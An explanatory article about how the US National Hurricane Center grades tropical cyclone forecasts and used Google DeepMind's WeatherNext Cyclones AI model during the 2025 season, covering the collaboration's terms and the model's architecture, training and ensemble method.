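# The National Hurricane Center's use of Google DeepMind's cyclone model in the 2025 season

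## How the National Hurricane Center makes and grades a forecast

The National Hurricane Center (NHC), in Miami, is the part of the US National Weather Service that forecasts tropical cyclones, including hurricanes, in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. In 2025 its forecasters used artificial intelligence (AI) weather models in real-time work for the first time. One of these models was WeatherNext Cyclones, which Google DeepMind and Google Research built with advice from NHC staff. Forecasters that year called it "Google DeepMind".

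The model drew attention because it predicted both where storms would go and how strong they would become well. In early November, Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reported that James Franklin, a retired chief forecaster of the NHC, had ranked it first on both counts in preliminary scores for the Atlantic and the Pacific. The NHC's final figures were less one-sided. Few people would have expected the strength forecasts to do so well. *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (2024) found that four earlier AI models, tested on storms from 2023, predicted tracks about as accurately as the best operational models but predicted wind speed less accurately than a simple formula based on past storms.

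### One forecast cycle

The NHC issues an official forecast for every active storm every six hours. The cycle nominally starts at 0000, 0600, 1200 or 1800 UTC, and the forecast comes out three hours later (11 pm, 5 am, 11 am or 5 pm in Miami in summer). Each forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and its intensity (the highest one-minute sustained surface wind) 12, 24, 36, 48, 60, 72, 96 and 120 hours ahead. It also gives the storm's size, measured by how far winds of certain strengths extend in each quadrant. Lead times count from the nominal start, so a "24-hour" forecast released at 1500 UTC describes the storm at 1200 UTC the next day, 21 hours after its release.

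Forecasters work through those three hours on a tight schedule, which Brown (2023) laid out in *Advisory Preparation Exercise* for forecasters from other weather services in the region. They spend the first 45 minutes establishing where the storm is and how strong it is, and the observations can disagree. In Brown's worked example, a reconnaissance aircraft put the centre of a tropical storm at 18.9°N, while estimates from satellite images put it at 19.3°N, about 24 nautical miles (n mi; 1 n mi is 1.85 km) farther north. The forecaster settled on 19.0°N and noted that the uncertainty was higher than usual. Five estimates of the wind ranged from 35 to 40 knots (kt; 1 kt is 1.15 mph). The storm's heading was north-northeast when measured over the previous six hours, but northwest over the previous 24. NHC forecasters usually prefer the longer period, because it smooths out short wobbles, unless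 the storm is turning.

At 45 minutes the forecaster sends these starting values to the supercomputer, and 15 minutes later receives guidance, the NHC's word for any model output that forecasters consult. The forecaster then has about an hour to decide on a track, a series of wind speeds and the storm's size before settling watches and warnings on a conference call with National Weather Service offices and the Department of Defense. Writing the public texts takes most of the remaining time.

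The models can disagree badly when the forecaster has to decide on a forecast. For the wind speed 36 hours ahead in Brown's example, one regional hurricane model gave 52 kt and another gave 76 kt. A tropical storm becomes a hurricane at 64 kt, so only the second of these predicted a hurricane. Two well-known combinations of models gave 66 and 72 kt, and the previous official forecast, six hours old, gave 62 kt. Then, 94 minutes into the cycle, the aircraft reported a surface wind of 53 kt, well above every estimate that had gone into the models, and the forecaster had to decide whether to start again.

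The forecaster explains the reasoning behind a forecast in a short public text called the Tropical Cyclone Discussion. In an example from the National Hurricane Center's training course *National Weather Service Products* (2025), the forecaster explains that the wind forecast follows a blend of two combined models, and that the new track has moved west because nearly all the track models did. These discussions are the best record made at the time of how much weight a forecaster gave a particular model on a given day.

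Coastal warnings depend on accurate forecasts one to two days ahead. The NHC issues a hurricane watch 48 hours before it expects the first tropical-storm-force winds, and a warning 36 hours before, because preparation becomes difficult once those winds arrive.

### The kinds of guidance

Physics models, which the NHC calls dynamical models, start from the present state of the atmosphere and solve the equations that govern its motion. Some cover the globe, and the two that matter most here are the American Global Forecast System (GFS) and the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Others are regional hurricane models, which place a much finer grid around the storm. These are the Hurricane Analysis and Forecast System (HAFS), which runs in two versions, and the older HWRF and HMON. Most physics models finish too late for the forecast cycle in which they start,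 so forecasters use the previous run, adjusted to match the storm's current position and strength.

Statistical models use a storm's location, recent motion, strength and date to estimate what it will do, based on how similar past storms behaved. They don't use the state of the atmosphere. Hybrid models, such as Decay-SHIPS and LGEM, forecast intensity by applying statistical relationships to a physics model's forecast of the surrounding atmosphere.

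AI weather models also begin from current conditions, but they apply relationships learned from decades of past weather instead of solving physics equations. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says AI models are useful because they run much faster than physics models and, since they work differently, make different kinds of errors.

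That difference matters for the last kind of guidance, the consensus, which combines several models into one forecast. Suppose one model puts a storm 60 n mi too far west and another puts it 40 n mi too far east. Their average is only 10 n mi too far west. Errors in the same direction don't cancel this way, so a consensus benefits most from models whose errors have different causes. TVCA, for Atlantic tracks, and IVCN, for intensity, are simple averages. The HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA) weights its member models by their past performance and is designed to remove their consistent biases.

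The grid spacings below come from the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models*. Most single-model codes end in "I" for "interpolated", the NHC's historical term for output shifted to match the current storm.

| Guidance | NHC code | Kind | Finest grid spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFS | GFSI | Global physics model | about 13 km |
| ECMWF | EMXI | Global physics model | about 9 km |
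| HAFS, versions A and B | HFAI, HFBI | Regional hurricane model | about 2 km |
| HWRF | HWFI | Regional hurricane model | 1.5 km |
| HMON | HMNI | Regional hurricane model | 2 km |
| Decay-SHIPS; LGEM | DSHP; LGEM | Statistical-dynamical, intensity only | – |
| WeatherNext Cyclones, ensemble mean | GDMI | AI model | 28 km |
| Track consensus, Atlantic | TVCA | Equal-weight average | – |
| Intensity consensus | IVCN | Equal-weight average | – |
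| Corrected consensus | HCCA | Weighted, bias-corrected; track and intensity | – |

The entry for WeatherNext Cyclones is an ensemble mean, which is the average of a set of forecasts from one system. This ensemble has 50 forecasts, which together show the range of possible outcomes.

### Why track and intensity have needed different models

A storm's track is easier to forecast than its intensity. Cangialosi (2021), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification*, compared a storm to a cork in a stream because the surrounding winds carry it along. The features that shape those winds are large and fairly easy to measure. To forecast the track, a model needs a good picture of the atmosphere over thousands of kilometres, including weather systems that may be an ocean away when the forecast starts. Global models have that picture, and a grid spacing of about 10 km is fine enough for track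 forecasts.

A storm's intensity depends on what happens near its centre. The strongest winds blow in a ring around the eye that may be only a few tens of kilometres across, and whether they strengthen depends on turbulent exchanges of heat and moisture in and around that ring. A model with a 10 km grid has only a handful of points across the ring, so it blurs the peak winds. Regional models were built with finer grids to resolve this core. Halving the grid spacing multiplies the computation by roughly eight, so a model of the whole globe at that resolution would take too long to produce a forecast, which has to be ready in hours. Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025) gave this trade-off as the reason a single physics model has struggled to excel at predicting both track and intensity.

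The NHC's own scores bear the division out, with some untidiness. Over the Atlantic seasons of 2023 to 2025, according to Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, the ECMWF model was the best individual model for track. For intensity it was hardly better than a statistical formula with no information about the current atmosphere. HWRF and HMON were the best individual models for intensity at most lead times, while HWRF was among the weaker ones for track. One version of HAFS, though, came close behind the leaders on track, so a fine grid did not rule out a decent track forecast. (WeatherNext Cyclones had too short a record to enter that three-year comparison.)

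By this reasoning, an AI model with a 28 km grid, coarser than any physics model in the table, should forecast intensity poorly. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy surprised scientists and that the explanation is still an open research question.

### How the NHC grades forecasts

After each season the NHC reviews every storm using all the data it can find, including observations that arrived too late for the forecasters. From these it produces the best track, a reconstruction of the storm's position, strength and size at six-hour intervals. Track error is the distance along the earth's surface between the forecast centre and the best-track centre at the same moment. Intensity error is the size of the difference between the forecast and best-track wind speeds, so a forecast 20 kt too strong counts the same as one 20 kt too weak.

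The best track involves judgement. Analysts deliberately smooth out wobbles too brief for a six-hourly record, so the track may place the centre of a strong hurricane 5 to 10 miles or more from where an aircraft found the eye at that hour. As a result, even the position at hour zero has an "error". This matters little at five days, when average errors exceed 100 n mi, but small differences between two models are less reliable at 12 hours, when average errors are about 20 n mi.

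The NHC grades a forecast only if the system was a tropical or subtropical cyclone both when the forecast began and at the time being forecast. Storms dissipate, move over cold water or change type, so fewer forecasts can be graded at longer lead times. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the NHC could grade 215 official forecasts at 12 hours but only 64 at 120 hours.

Raw errors also depend on how awkward the storms were. A year of hurricanes moving steadily west will flatter everyone. The NHC therefore reports skill as well, the percentage by which a forecast beats a simple baseline:

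skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for track is CLIPER5, short for "climatology and persistence", a regression on the storm's position, strength, recent motion and date. It does not use data on the surrounding weather. The baseline for intensity is Decay-SHIFOR5, a similar regression that also accounts for weakening over land. From 2020 to 2024, official Atlantic track forecasts for 48 hours ahead missed by 58.7 n mi on average and CLIPER5 missed by 203.1 n mi, which gives a skill of 71%. For intensity, the official forecasts missed by 10.0 kt and Decay-SHIFOR5 by 16.5 kt, a skill of 39%. A skill of zero means the forecast was no better than the baseline, and a negative skill means it was worse.

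Critics object that these baselines measure difficulty poorly and that a consensus of models would be a fairer comparison for human forecasters. Cangialosi and colleagues responded by citing an unpublished NHC study covering 1990 to 2009. Year-to-year changes in CLIPER5's error accounted for 67% of the variance in the official track error at 24 hours, 40% at 72 hours and 23% at 120 hours. For intensity, the share was between 50% and 69% at every lead time. They concluded that the baselines are suitable, if imperfect, over a season and probably less useful for a single storm. The 120-hour track figure is weak support for the baselines, since it leaves more than three-quarters of the variance unexplained.

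Comparing models directly with one another avoids much of this problem, provided they are all graded on the same forecasts. The NHC calls this a homogeneous comparison. Without that rule, a model that was missing during the hardest storm of the year would look better because it skipped those forecasts. The rule also shrinks the sample, because if one model is missing, the NHC has to drop that forecast for all of them. To limit the loss, the NHC's 2025 comparison included only models that were available at least two-thirds of the time.

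Some of the people responsible for the grading also worked on the Google study. Google DeepMind listed Cangialosi and Martinez, the first two names on the verification report, as co-authors on its 2026 paper in *Nature*, along with Franklin. The grading method leaves them little room for favouritism because, once the best track is settled, every error is calculated as a distance or a difference.

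### The 2025 season

The Atlantic produced 13 tropical storms in 2025, five of which became hurricanes. The 30-year averages are 14 and seven. Three of the five, Erin, Humberto and Melissa, reached Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale (winds of at least 137 kt). Only 2005 had more Category 5 hurricanes. The season started slowly and went quiet again around its usual peak in September. About 70% of its activity came after 10 September. No hurricane struck the United States, for the first time since 2015, as Reinhart noted in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*. Melissa hit Jamaica at Category 5 on 28 October and Cuba the next day, and killed 93 people across the Caribbean.

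The strength of these storms was hard to forecast. Rapid intensification, a rise in maximum wind of at least 30 kt in 24 hours, is among the NHC's biggest difficulties because it can turn a modest storm into a dangerous one between one day's warnings and the next. Erin's winds rose by 75 kt in a day. The Atlantic had 23 episodes in 2025, only slightly more than usual, but they made up a larger share of cases, about a tenth, because there were fewer forecasts. Decay-SHIFOR5's intensity errors ran as much as 90% above their average for the previous five years. CLIPER5's track errors stayed within 8% of theirs, which suggests that the tracks were about as hard to forecast as usual.

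The NHC issued 240 Atlantic forecasts, well below the long-term mean of about 325. These amount to fewer than 240 independent tests, because forecasts made six hours apart for the same hurricane tend to have similar errors, and a few long-lived storms accounted for many of the forecasts. The NHC also issued 298 forecasts for the eastern North Pacific, which it grades separately, in a season when both track and intensity were somewhat easier than usual to predict.

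## How the collaboration with Google DeepMind was set up

Google DeepMind's weather team and the NHC began talking informally around the end of 2023, about 18 months before the company's cyclone model reached forecasters. Peter Battaglia, who leads the team, described these talks at a June 2025 press briefing covered by VentureBeat. When the talks began, AI weather models had a reputation for predicting a storm's path well but its strength badly.

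### What earlier AI models could do

*Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, by Mark DeMaria, James Franklin and five colleagues, provided detailed evidence for that reputation in September 2024. The team used the NHC's own procedures to evaluate four AI models: two versions of NVIDIA's FourCastNet, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast. Most of the team worked at the Cooperative Institute for Research in the Atmosphere (CIRA), which Colorado State University runs under an agreement with the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the National Weather Service.

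The team started every model from the same GFS estimate of the atmosphere and used one program to find each storm's centre and strongest wind in the output. The sample included more than 1,200 forecasts of northern-hemisphere storms from May to November 2023, a period outside every model's training data.

All the AI models except the older FourCastNet roughly matched the ECMWF model on track, and GraphCast did best at long range. For storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, the team also adjusted each run to the storm's current position, as the NHC does with late models. With this adjustment, GraphCast's five-day track error was 28% smaller than the ECMWF model's. In the larger sample, without the adjustment, its lead was at most 13% and not statistically significant. Adding all four AI models to an average of six physics models cut the average's five-day track error by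 11%. The NHC's official five-day forecasts had been improving by about 2% a year, so this cut equaled more than five years of improvement at that rate.

The intensity forecasts were very poor. Before adjustment, their average error grew to about 40 kt by the third day, enough to make a 100 kt hurricane look like a 60 kt tropical storm. Nearly every forecast was too weak. Adjusting the forecasts to the storm's current strength removed part of the error, but adding all four models to the intensity consensus still made it worse at every lead time. (The older FourCastNet also produced three forecasts with winds above 500 kt. The team left these out, since any forecaster would have thrown them away.)

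DeMaria and colleagues traced some of the weakness to how such models are trained. Training aims to minimize the difference between predicted and actual winds at every point on the map. If a model predicts a storm of the right strength 15 km from the right place, the error is counted twice, once where it predicted strong winds that did not occur and again where it missed the ones that did. A weaker, broader storm would have produced a smaller error. To test this, the team took a simplified storm with winds of 53 kt, shifted it by 15 km, and calculated which strength and width would best match the original. They repeated this 28 times to imitate a seven-day forecast in six-hour steps. The storm weakened and spread out, and its winds ended up close to those in the AI forecasts.

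The storms in the real models' forecasts lost strength faster than this in the first day. The team thought the training data were probably also a cause, because all four models had trained on a reconstruction of past weather that underestimates peak winds. They concluded that accurate intensity forecasts would probably need different data and a different training method.

### From informal talks to a preview in Miami

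Google's researchers had reached a similar view of their own models. Meares (2025) acknowledged in *How we’re using AI to help track and predict cyclones*, on Google's company blog, that GraphCast and its successors predicted intensity poorly and that forecasters did not fully trust them. Nolan (2025) reported in *Weather forecasting is getting harder. DeepMind’s AI just passed a real test* that Tom Andersson, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, became interested in the field after experts told him that AI models could not yet predict storm strength reliably.

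One difficulty was that there were few cyclones to train a model on. In *AI Hurricane Forecasting, a new hammer in the toolbox* (Barosh, 2025), Kate Musgrave, a CIRA scientist and one of DeMaria's co-authors, pointed out that the whole world has at most about a hundred cyclones a year, whereas every place has a temperature every day. To address this, Google trained WeatherNext Cyclones on records of nearly 5,000 past cyclones as well as on general weather data.

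In March 2025 Andersson and Ferran Alet, who led the model's development, went to the NHC's headquarters in Miami to show the model to staff. According to Meares, the audience included a leading hurricane specialist who had once written a paper suggesting that track forecasts might be nearing their limit. Andersson recalled that the specialist, reacting to results for past storms, called the model's performance "potentially revolutionary". This recollection appears in the developer's own publication.

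The Google team also showed NHC forecasters what the model would have predicted for Hurricane Otis, which strengthened rapidly before striking Mexico in 2023. Many models had predicted that Otis would stay fairly weak. According to VentureBeat, Andersson said the forecasters thought the new model would probably have given them an earlier sign of the danger. Otis shows why they were interested, but a single storm that the developers picked afterwards is little evidence of how often the model would raise a false alarm.

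Google then gave live forecasts to "trusted testers" before releasing them to the public. Meares wrote that the testers had had access for about two months. The article is dated August, but Meares described the June launch as new, so the testing probably began in April. Google asked the testers about the forecasts' presentation and accuracy.

Olivia Graham, a product manager at Google Research, went through the display with an NHC forecaster. It then showed predictions for existing storms. The forecaster found it helpful but told Graham that much of the job concerns storms that have not formed yet. Google responded by building an "expert mode" for the trusted testers. It covers the map with small circles, each representing one of the model's 50 forecasts, or about a 2% chance that a cyclone will form. Ten circles clustered off the coast of Africa would mean a chance of roughly 20%. The user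 can also see where each potential storm would go and how strong it would become.

### The launch and the pre-season tests

On 12 June 2025 Google opened Weather Lab, a free public website for its weather models, and announced its partnership with the NHC. The site displayed live predictions from WeatherNext Cyclones and two older Google models next to physics forecasts from the ECMWF. It also offered more than two years of past predictions for download so that outside researchers could check the model.

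Google DeepMind published its own test results the same day, covering the 2023 and 2024 seasons in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. In those tests, the model's five-day track forecasts were on average 140 km (76 n mi) closer to the storm's true position than those of ENS, the ECMWF's ensemble of physics forecasts. The model's five-day forecasts were about as accurate as ENS's forecasts at three and a half days, so Google described the gain as a day and a half, an advance that had typically taken more than a decade. The model's intensity forecasts had a smaller average error than those of HAFS. Its forecasts of storm size were roughly as good as those of physics models, although Google called that result preliminary.

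Google's staff ran these tests themselves. They followed the NHC's grading rules, which removes the most obvious ways of making a model look better than it is, but their choice of comparison models was more favorable to Google's. NHC forecasters rely heavily on consensus forecasts, which are usually more accurate than any single model, so a lead over ENS or HAFS does not show how much the new model would add to the guidance forecasters already had. HWRF and HMON also generally predicted intensity better than HAFS.

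Alet later told Nolan that the model could give warnings of the same quality about a day and a half earlier. The published figure supports a narrower claim, because it is for track forecasts five days ahead. Coastal watches and warnings depend on forecasts for the next day or two, which have much less track error to reduce.

CIRA evaluated the model separately. Google quoted Musgrave's finding that the model had "comparable or greater skill than the best operational models" for both track and intensity, and her hope of confirming this on live forecasts during the season. Her comparison is more useful than Google's because it covers the best models in use, and her conclusion is more cautious.

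VentureBeat described Musgrave's evaluation as independent, which is only partly right. CIRA's staff did not build the model, but Google listed the institute among its collaborators, and CIRA's *NSF AI-Ready Testbed for Tropical Cyclones* describes a joint effort with Google DeepMind to improve cyclone forecasts. Musgrave and DeMaria are also among the authors Google lists for the 2026 *Nature* paper on the model. But both had earlier co-authored the 2024 results, in which Google's GraphCast did poorly on intensity.

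### Who did what, and on what terms

The partners described the NHC's part in different ways. Graham told Meares that Google was "co-developing" the technology with NHC staff, and the National Weather Service also describes a partnership to develop the model. In the launch announcement, however, Google credited the development to two of its own research groups and thanked the NHC as a collaborator, alongside CIRA, the UK Met Office, the University of Tokyo and others. Bryan Norcross, a television hurricane specialist, also advised the team, according to FOX Weather's *Google releases AI-based weather model aimed at improving hurricane forecasts*.

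The known contributions fit the narrower description better. Google's engineers designed, trained and ran the model. NHC staff told them what forecasters needed and gave feedback on the results. Those needs included the expert mode and delivery of each forecast within six and a half hours of the time of its starting data.

NOAA set out a similar division of work when it announced a formal agreement with Google, which MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, dated to 2 July. Google would supply forecasts in near real time and maintain Weather Lab. NOAA would provide data and output from its own models, and would routinely evaluate new and updated versions of Google's models. They would jointly report their progress to scientists and the public. Forecasters had been seeing live predictions for at least three weeks by then. NOAA did not say when the agreement was signed.

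The agreement is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a standard contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. Under the general rules in NOAA's *Partnerships Overview*, the agency may contribute staff, facilities, expertise and intellectual property but no funding, while the partner may also contribute money. CRADAs typically last one to five years and cannot be used to buy services, according to NOAA's *CRADA Partnerships Frequently Asked Questions*. According to NOAA's *Getting Started*, the parties may also share patents and keep their results confidential for up to five years, exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

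It is unclear how far Google and the NHC used these options. In its announcement, NOAA gave no duration, sum of money, or terms for data ownership or use. The general rules imply that Google received no federal money for this work, but they don't specify whether Google paid NOAA anything or whether either side can withhold results.

Google and NOAA had worked together before, on different terms. In 2020, NOAA announced a three-year agreement between its satellite service and Google to test AI on satellite and environmental data. The two sides shared the cost, reported as about $10 million in Route Fifty's *NOAA Partners with Google to Boost Weather Forecasts with AI* (2020). That figure included the work of existing researchers and projects, so it was not all new money.

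### What "experimental" meant

Both partners called WeatherNext Cyclones experimental throughout the 2025 season, even though forecasters consulted its output while preparing official forecasts. Google used the label to mean that the model was still under development. Weather Lab carried a notice that its predictions were not official warnings and that the public should get those from national weather services.

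For the NHC, the label had more to do with the limited evidence. The model had done well on past storms but had no record in a live season, when forecasts have to arrive on time and nobody knows the outcome. Hogsett, of the NHC, told the National Weather Service that staff tested the AI tools thoroughly before using any of them for operational decisions. Forecasters then began using them as guidance while gaining experience during the season. They could view the Google ensemble in an experimental version of AWIPS, the software they normally use to display weather data. Battaglia had said at the launch that the NHC would decide how to use the model.

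The model could influence official forecasts while it was still being tested. If a forecaster shifted the official track towards the model's prediction, warnings based on that track could change too. Forecasters were the public's safeguard, because they could compare the model's predictions with other information and ignore the model.

People outside the NHC could also compare the model's forecasts with the official ones. In late June, WJXT's *National Hurricane Center teams up with Google AI to improve hurricane forecasts* (2025) showed viewers in Jacksonville, Florida, a map with the model's positions for Tropical Storm Andrea just north of the official track. In early October, Nolan reported that the NHC was still evaluating the model. Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025) reported that by the end of November, NHC forecasters had referred to the model in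 many of their public discussions, especially during Hurricane Melissa.

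## How the model produces a cyclone forecast

WeatherNext Cyclones predicts global weather and cyclones in a single calculation. It starts from two recent maps of the atmosphere, predicts the map for six hours later, and repeats this step until it reaches 15 days. Each step also produces a set of storm grids. A separate program, called a tracker, reads every cyclone's position, strength and size from these grids. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduced the underlying weather model. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, *Nature*, August 2026) described the version that also predicts cyclones.

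### One six-hour step

The two starting maps come from the ECMWF. Four times a day it combines new observations with a recent forecast from its physics model to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. Meteorologists call this estimate an analysis. WeatherNext Cyclones takes the latest analysis and the one from six hours earlier, which together show how the weather is changing. It does not process observations itself, so it still depends on a physics model for its starting point.

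Each map is a grid with a point every 0.25° of latitude and longitude (about 28 km at the equator), which makes just over a million points. At 13 pressure levels, from near the surface to a height of about 20 km, the map gives the temperature, humidity, wind in three directions and the altitude at which that pressure occurs. At the surface, it gives the air temperature, wind and pressure, and the temperature of the sea. The model also receives a map of land, sea and mountains, and the time of day and year. It predicts the same weather variables for six hours later and the rain that falls in between, which comes to about 87 million numbers.

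A neural network calculates the forecast in three stages. First, a graph neural network, which passes information along links between points, gathers the values from the grid onto a coarser mesh of 40,962 points spread almost evenly around the globe. Each mesh point summarizes about 25 grid points on average. Next, a transformer, the type of network used in language models, updates the mesh 24 times. In each update, it can use information from points up to 32 links away, or nearly 4,000 km, to update a mesh point, and it calculates how much weight to give each one. Finally, a second graph neural network converts the mesh back into a weather map on the original grid. The mesh figures come from *WeatherNext Cyclones*, an adaptation of the model that the developer kashif made after Google released the original in 2026.

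The network has about 180 million adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. In a single test step from 7 October 2024, kashif measured an error of 0.8°C in the air temperature near the surface. Assuming that nothing would change for six hours gave an error of 2.6°C. (The date falls within the model's training period, so the test gives an idea of scale but says little about accuracy.)

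The new map then replaces the older of the two inputs, and the model takes its next step. A 15-day forecast needs 60 steps and takes about a minute on one of Google's AI chips. WeatherNext Cyclones runs its network once per step, compared with about 40 times for GenCast, Google's previous ensemble model.

### Training on weather and on storms

Google's team trained the network on nearly 20 terabytes of weather data from two collections. The larger is ERA5, the ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. The team used about 57,000 maps from it, one for every six hours between 1979 and January 2018. The ECMWF made them all with one version of its physics model, so the record is consistent, but ERA5 is not available in real time. The other collection holds the ECMWF's operational analyses since 2016, the kind of map the model starts from in live use. The training data for the version that ran in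 the 2025 season extended through 2024.

The records of nearly 5,000 storms come from IBTrACS, an international archive of best tracks. The team used the values that US agencies had assigned to storms worldwide, because other countries' agencies average the wind over different periods. The archive has gaps, especially in storm size, but the team could fill some of them by deduction. If a storm's highest wind is 45 kt, for example, the radius of its 50 kt winds must be zero.

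The best tracks include realistic peak winds, which both weather collections lack. The NHC also grades forecasts against best tracks, so the model, unlike a physics model, trained directly on the quantities it would later be graded on.

The first 500,000 of about 575,000 training rounds used weather data but no storm data, on a coarser 1° grid. After moving to the 0.25° grid, the team spent 5,000 rounds adjusting only the part of the network that produces storm grids, then 20,000 adjusting the whole network. The last 18,000 rounds used operational analyses and ran the network on its own output for up to eight steps, or two days of weather, so that training also penalized errors that build up from step to step. Alet and colleagues reported in their 2025 paper that versions without this last kind of training occasionally drifted into physically impossible weather late in a forecast.

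### Turning storm records into grids and back

IBTrACS is a table in which each row gives one storm's position, wind and size at one time. The network works with maps, so the team converted the rows into grids. The first grid shows where storms exist. It is zero almost everywhere and rises to 1 in a bell-shaped bump at the centre of each storm. The bump makes the error grow with distance, because a near miss still overlaps the right answer. If the grid marked only a single point, a forecast that missed by one grid cell would count as equally wrong as one that missed by an ocean.

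The other grids hold the storm's maximum wind, its central pressure, the distance from its centre to the strongest winds, and how far winds of 34, 50 and 64 kt extend in each of four quadrants. Each grid has values only near a storm's centre, and training ignores the blank points elsewhere. The trained network still produces a value at every point, which is the value a storm would have if its centre were there. The model therefore predicts a storm's position separately from its strength.

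The values extend 120 km from each centre. *Nature*'s *Peer Review File* for the study, which contains the referees' reports and the authors' replies, explains this choice. The distance covers several grid points but is short enough that two storms should not overlap, because storms in the archive are always more than 240 km apart. The authors did not test other distances, since retraining the model for each test would have been expensive. They also gave the grids for existence, wind and pressure extra weight in training, because storms occupy so little of the globe.

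The tracker reverses the conversion. For a storm that already exists, it starts at the observed position. At each six-hour step, it looks for the bump near the storm's last position and places the new centre there, ignoring candidates with a value below 0.3, a threshold the team chose by judgement. It then interpolates between the surrounding grid points to get the storm's properties at that centre, a method Google introduced in late September 2025. For example, if the centre lies a quarter of the way from a point with a wind of 90 kt to one with 98 kt, the tracker gives 92 kt. The tracker can also start a new track when a bump appears where there was no storm, which is how the system predicts that a cyclone will form.

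Trackers for other global models instead search the predicted weather map for an area of low pressure with warm air above it, and usually read off the strongest wind nearby. On a coarse map, that wind is too weak. The problem was still common in 2026, when Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues described AI weather models' "persistent tendency to underestimate storm strength" in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*.

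### How one model gives 50 different forecasts

The ensemble's 50 forecasts differ partly because of random numbers inside the network. For each forecast, the program draws 32 new random numbers at every six-hour step. These slightly rescale and shift the signals in layers throughout the network, in the same way at every location on the globe. Each draw in effect produces a slightly different network, or mathematical function, so the team calls the design a functional generative network. Some physics ensembles similarly vary uncertain quantities in their equations.

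The forecasts also differ because the team trained four copies of the network, each from different random initial parameters. The copies should give similar answers except where the training data leave room for doubt. Each forecast uses one copy for all its steps. In live use, the system runs 16 forecasts from each copy and keeps 50 of the 64, taking 13 from each of two copies and 12 from each of the other two. The team told *Nature*'s referees that they had informally tried more than four copies without seeing a significant gain, but they did not publish a test.

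All 50 forecasts start from the same pair of analyses, so if those analyses put a weather system in the wrong place, every forecast starts with that mistake. Physics ensembles usually start their members from slightly different states, because nobody knows the current state of the atmosphere exactly. WeatherNext Cyclones does not account for this uncertainty. An early draft of the *Nature* study implied that it did, but the authors corrected the text after a referee questioned the claim.

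### The training score

Training adjusts the network to lower a score called the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which grades a set of forecasts against a single outcome. The team used this version:

CRPS = (1/N) Σₙ |xₙ − y| − [1 / (2N(N − 1))] Σₙ,ₘ |xₙ − xₘ|

Here N is the number of forecasts, x₁ to x_N are their values, and y is what happened. The first term is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome. The second is half the average distance between pairs of forecasts. Lower scores are better, and the score for a wind forecast is in knots.

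In training, the network makes two forecasts at a time, which is the minimum the formula allows. More would give a steadier estimate of the score, but with the same computing power the team could then train on fewer weather situations at once. For two forecasts the formula becomes:

CRPS = (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) / 2 − |x₁ − x₂| / 2

Suppose the two forecasts for a hurricane are 80 kt and 100 kt, and its winds reach 110 kt. The forecasts miss by 30 and 10 kt, an average of 20 kt. The score is this average minus half the gap between the forecasts, or 20 − 10 = 10 kt. If the winds had reached 90 kt, the average miss would have been 10 kt and the score zero. Two forecasts score zero whenever the outcome falls between them. Otherwise, the score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer forecast.

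Over many cases, forecasts whose spread matches the real uncertainty get the best (lowest) average score. The two forecasts use independent random numbers, so when the spread is too wide, both often land far from the outcome on the same side. When it is too narrow, both tend to miss together.

This also removes one cause of the weak storms in earlier AI models. If a storm is equally likely to end up at 60 kt or 120 kt, a model that always predicts 90 kt will miss by 30 kt every time and score 30. A model that picks 60 or 120 at random for each of its two forecasts scores 60 when both are wrong, which happens a quarter of the time, and zero otherwise, for an average of 15. Training on CRPS therefore favours a range of distinct, realistic storms over a single compromise storm that never occurs.

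The score can't fully explain the model's better intensity forecasts. GenCast also produces an ensemble of distinct forecasts, but the winds on its maps were still much too weak in cyclones. According to the *Nature* study, this was because the weather data was coarse.

CRPS is also calculated separately for each variable at each location and then averaged. In principle, a network could score well everywhere while producing maps in which the weather in one place is unrelated to the weather nearby. After a referee raised this concern, the authors compared the model with GenCast on averages and maximum values over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across, where a forecast can do well only if neighbouring places vary together realistically. WeatherNext Cyclones scored better in all the comparisons of averages and 99% of those of maximum values, although GenCast had trained on whole maps.

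Alet and colleagues speculated in 2025 that this works because 32 random numbers, shared across the globe, control all the variation in the model's 87 million outputs. With so few numbers to vary, the easiest way for the model to forecast well at every location may be to learn how locations vary together. Some long-range humidity forecasts still contain a faint honeycomb pattern that follows the network's mesh.

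### What improved track and what improved intensity

WeatherNext Cyclones differs from the underlying weather model in two ways. It was trained on storm records, and its tracker reads storms directly from the storm grids. To separate the effects of these differences, Alet and colleagues used storms from 2023 to run two ablations, which are experiments that change one part of a system and keep the rest the same.

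| What changed | What stayed the same | Effect on track | Effect on intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm records added to the training | Conventional tracker, reading the weather map | Slightly smaller error from 5¼ to 7 days ahead | Negligible |
| Tracker reads the storm grids instead of the weather map | Network trained on weather and storms | Slightly smaller error at short lead times | Consistently smaller error |

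The improvement in intensity forecasts thus came from reading the storm's strength directly. The conventional tracker was a strong baseline, because the team had it estimate the wind from the storm's central pressure, which works better on a coarse map than reading the wind itself. The storm records still contributed to the intensity forecasts, since there would be no storm grids to read without them. The first experiment shows only that training on storms barely changed the strength of the cyclones on the weather map.

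Both gains in track accuracy were small, so most of the model's skill at predicting tracks must come from the underlying weather forecast. The gain at short lead times arises because the new tracker can place a storm between grid points, while the conventional one can place it only at a grid point. One or two days ahead, track errors are small enough that rounding to a 28 km grid accounts for a noticeable part of them.

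### Inferring the core without simulating it

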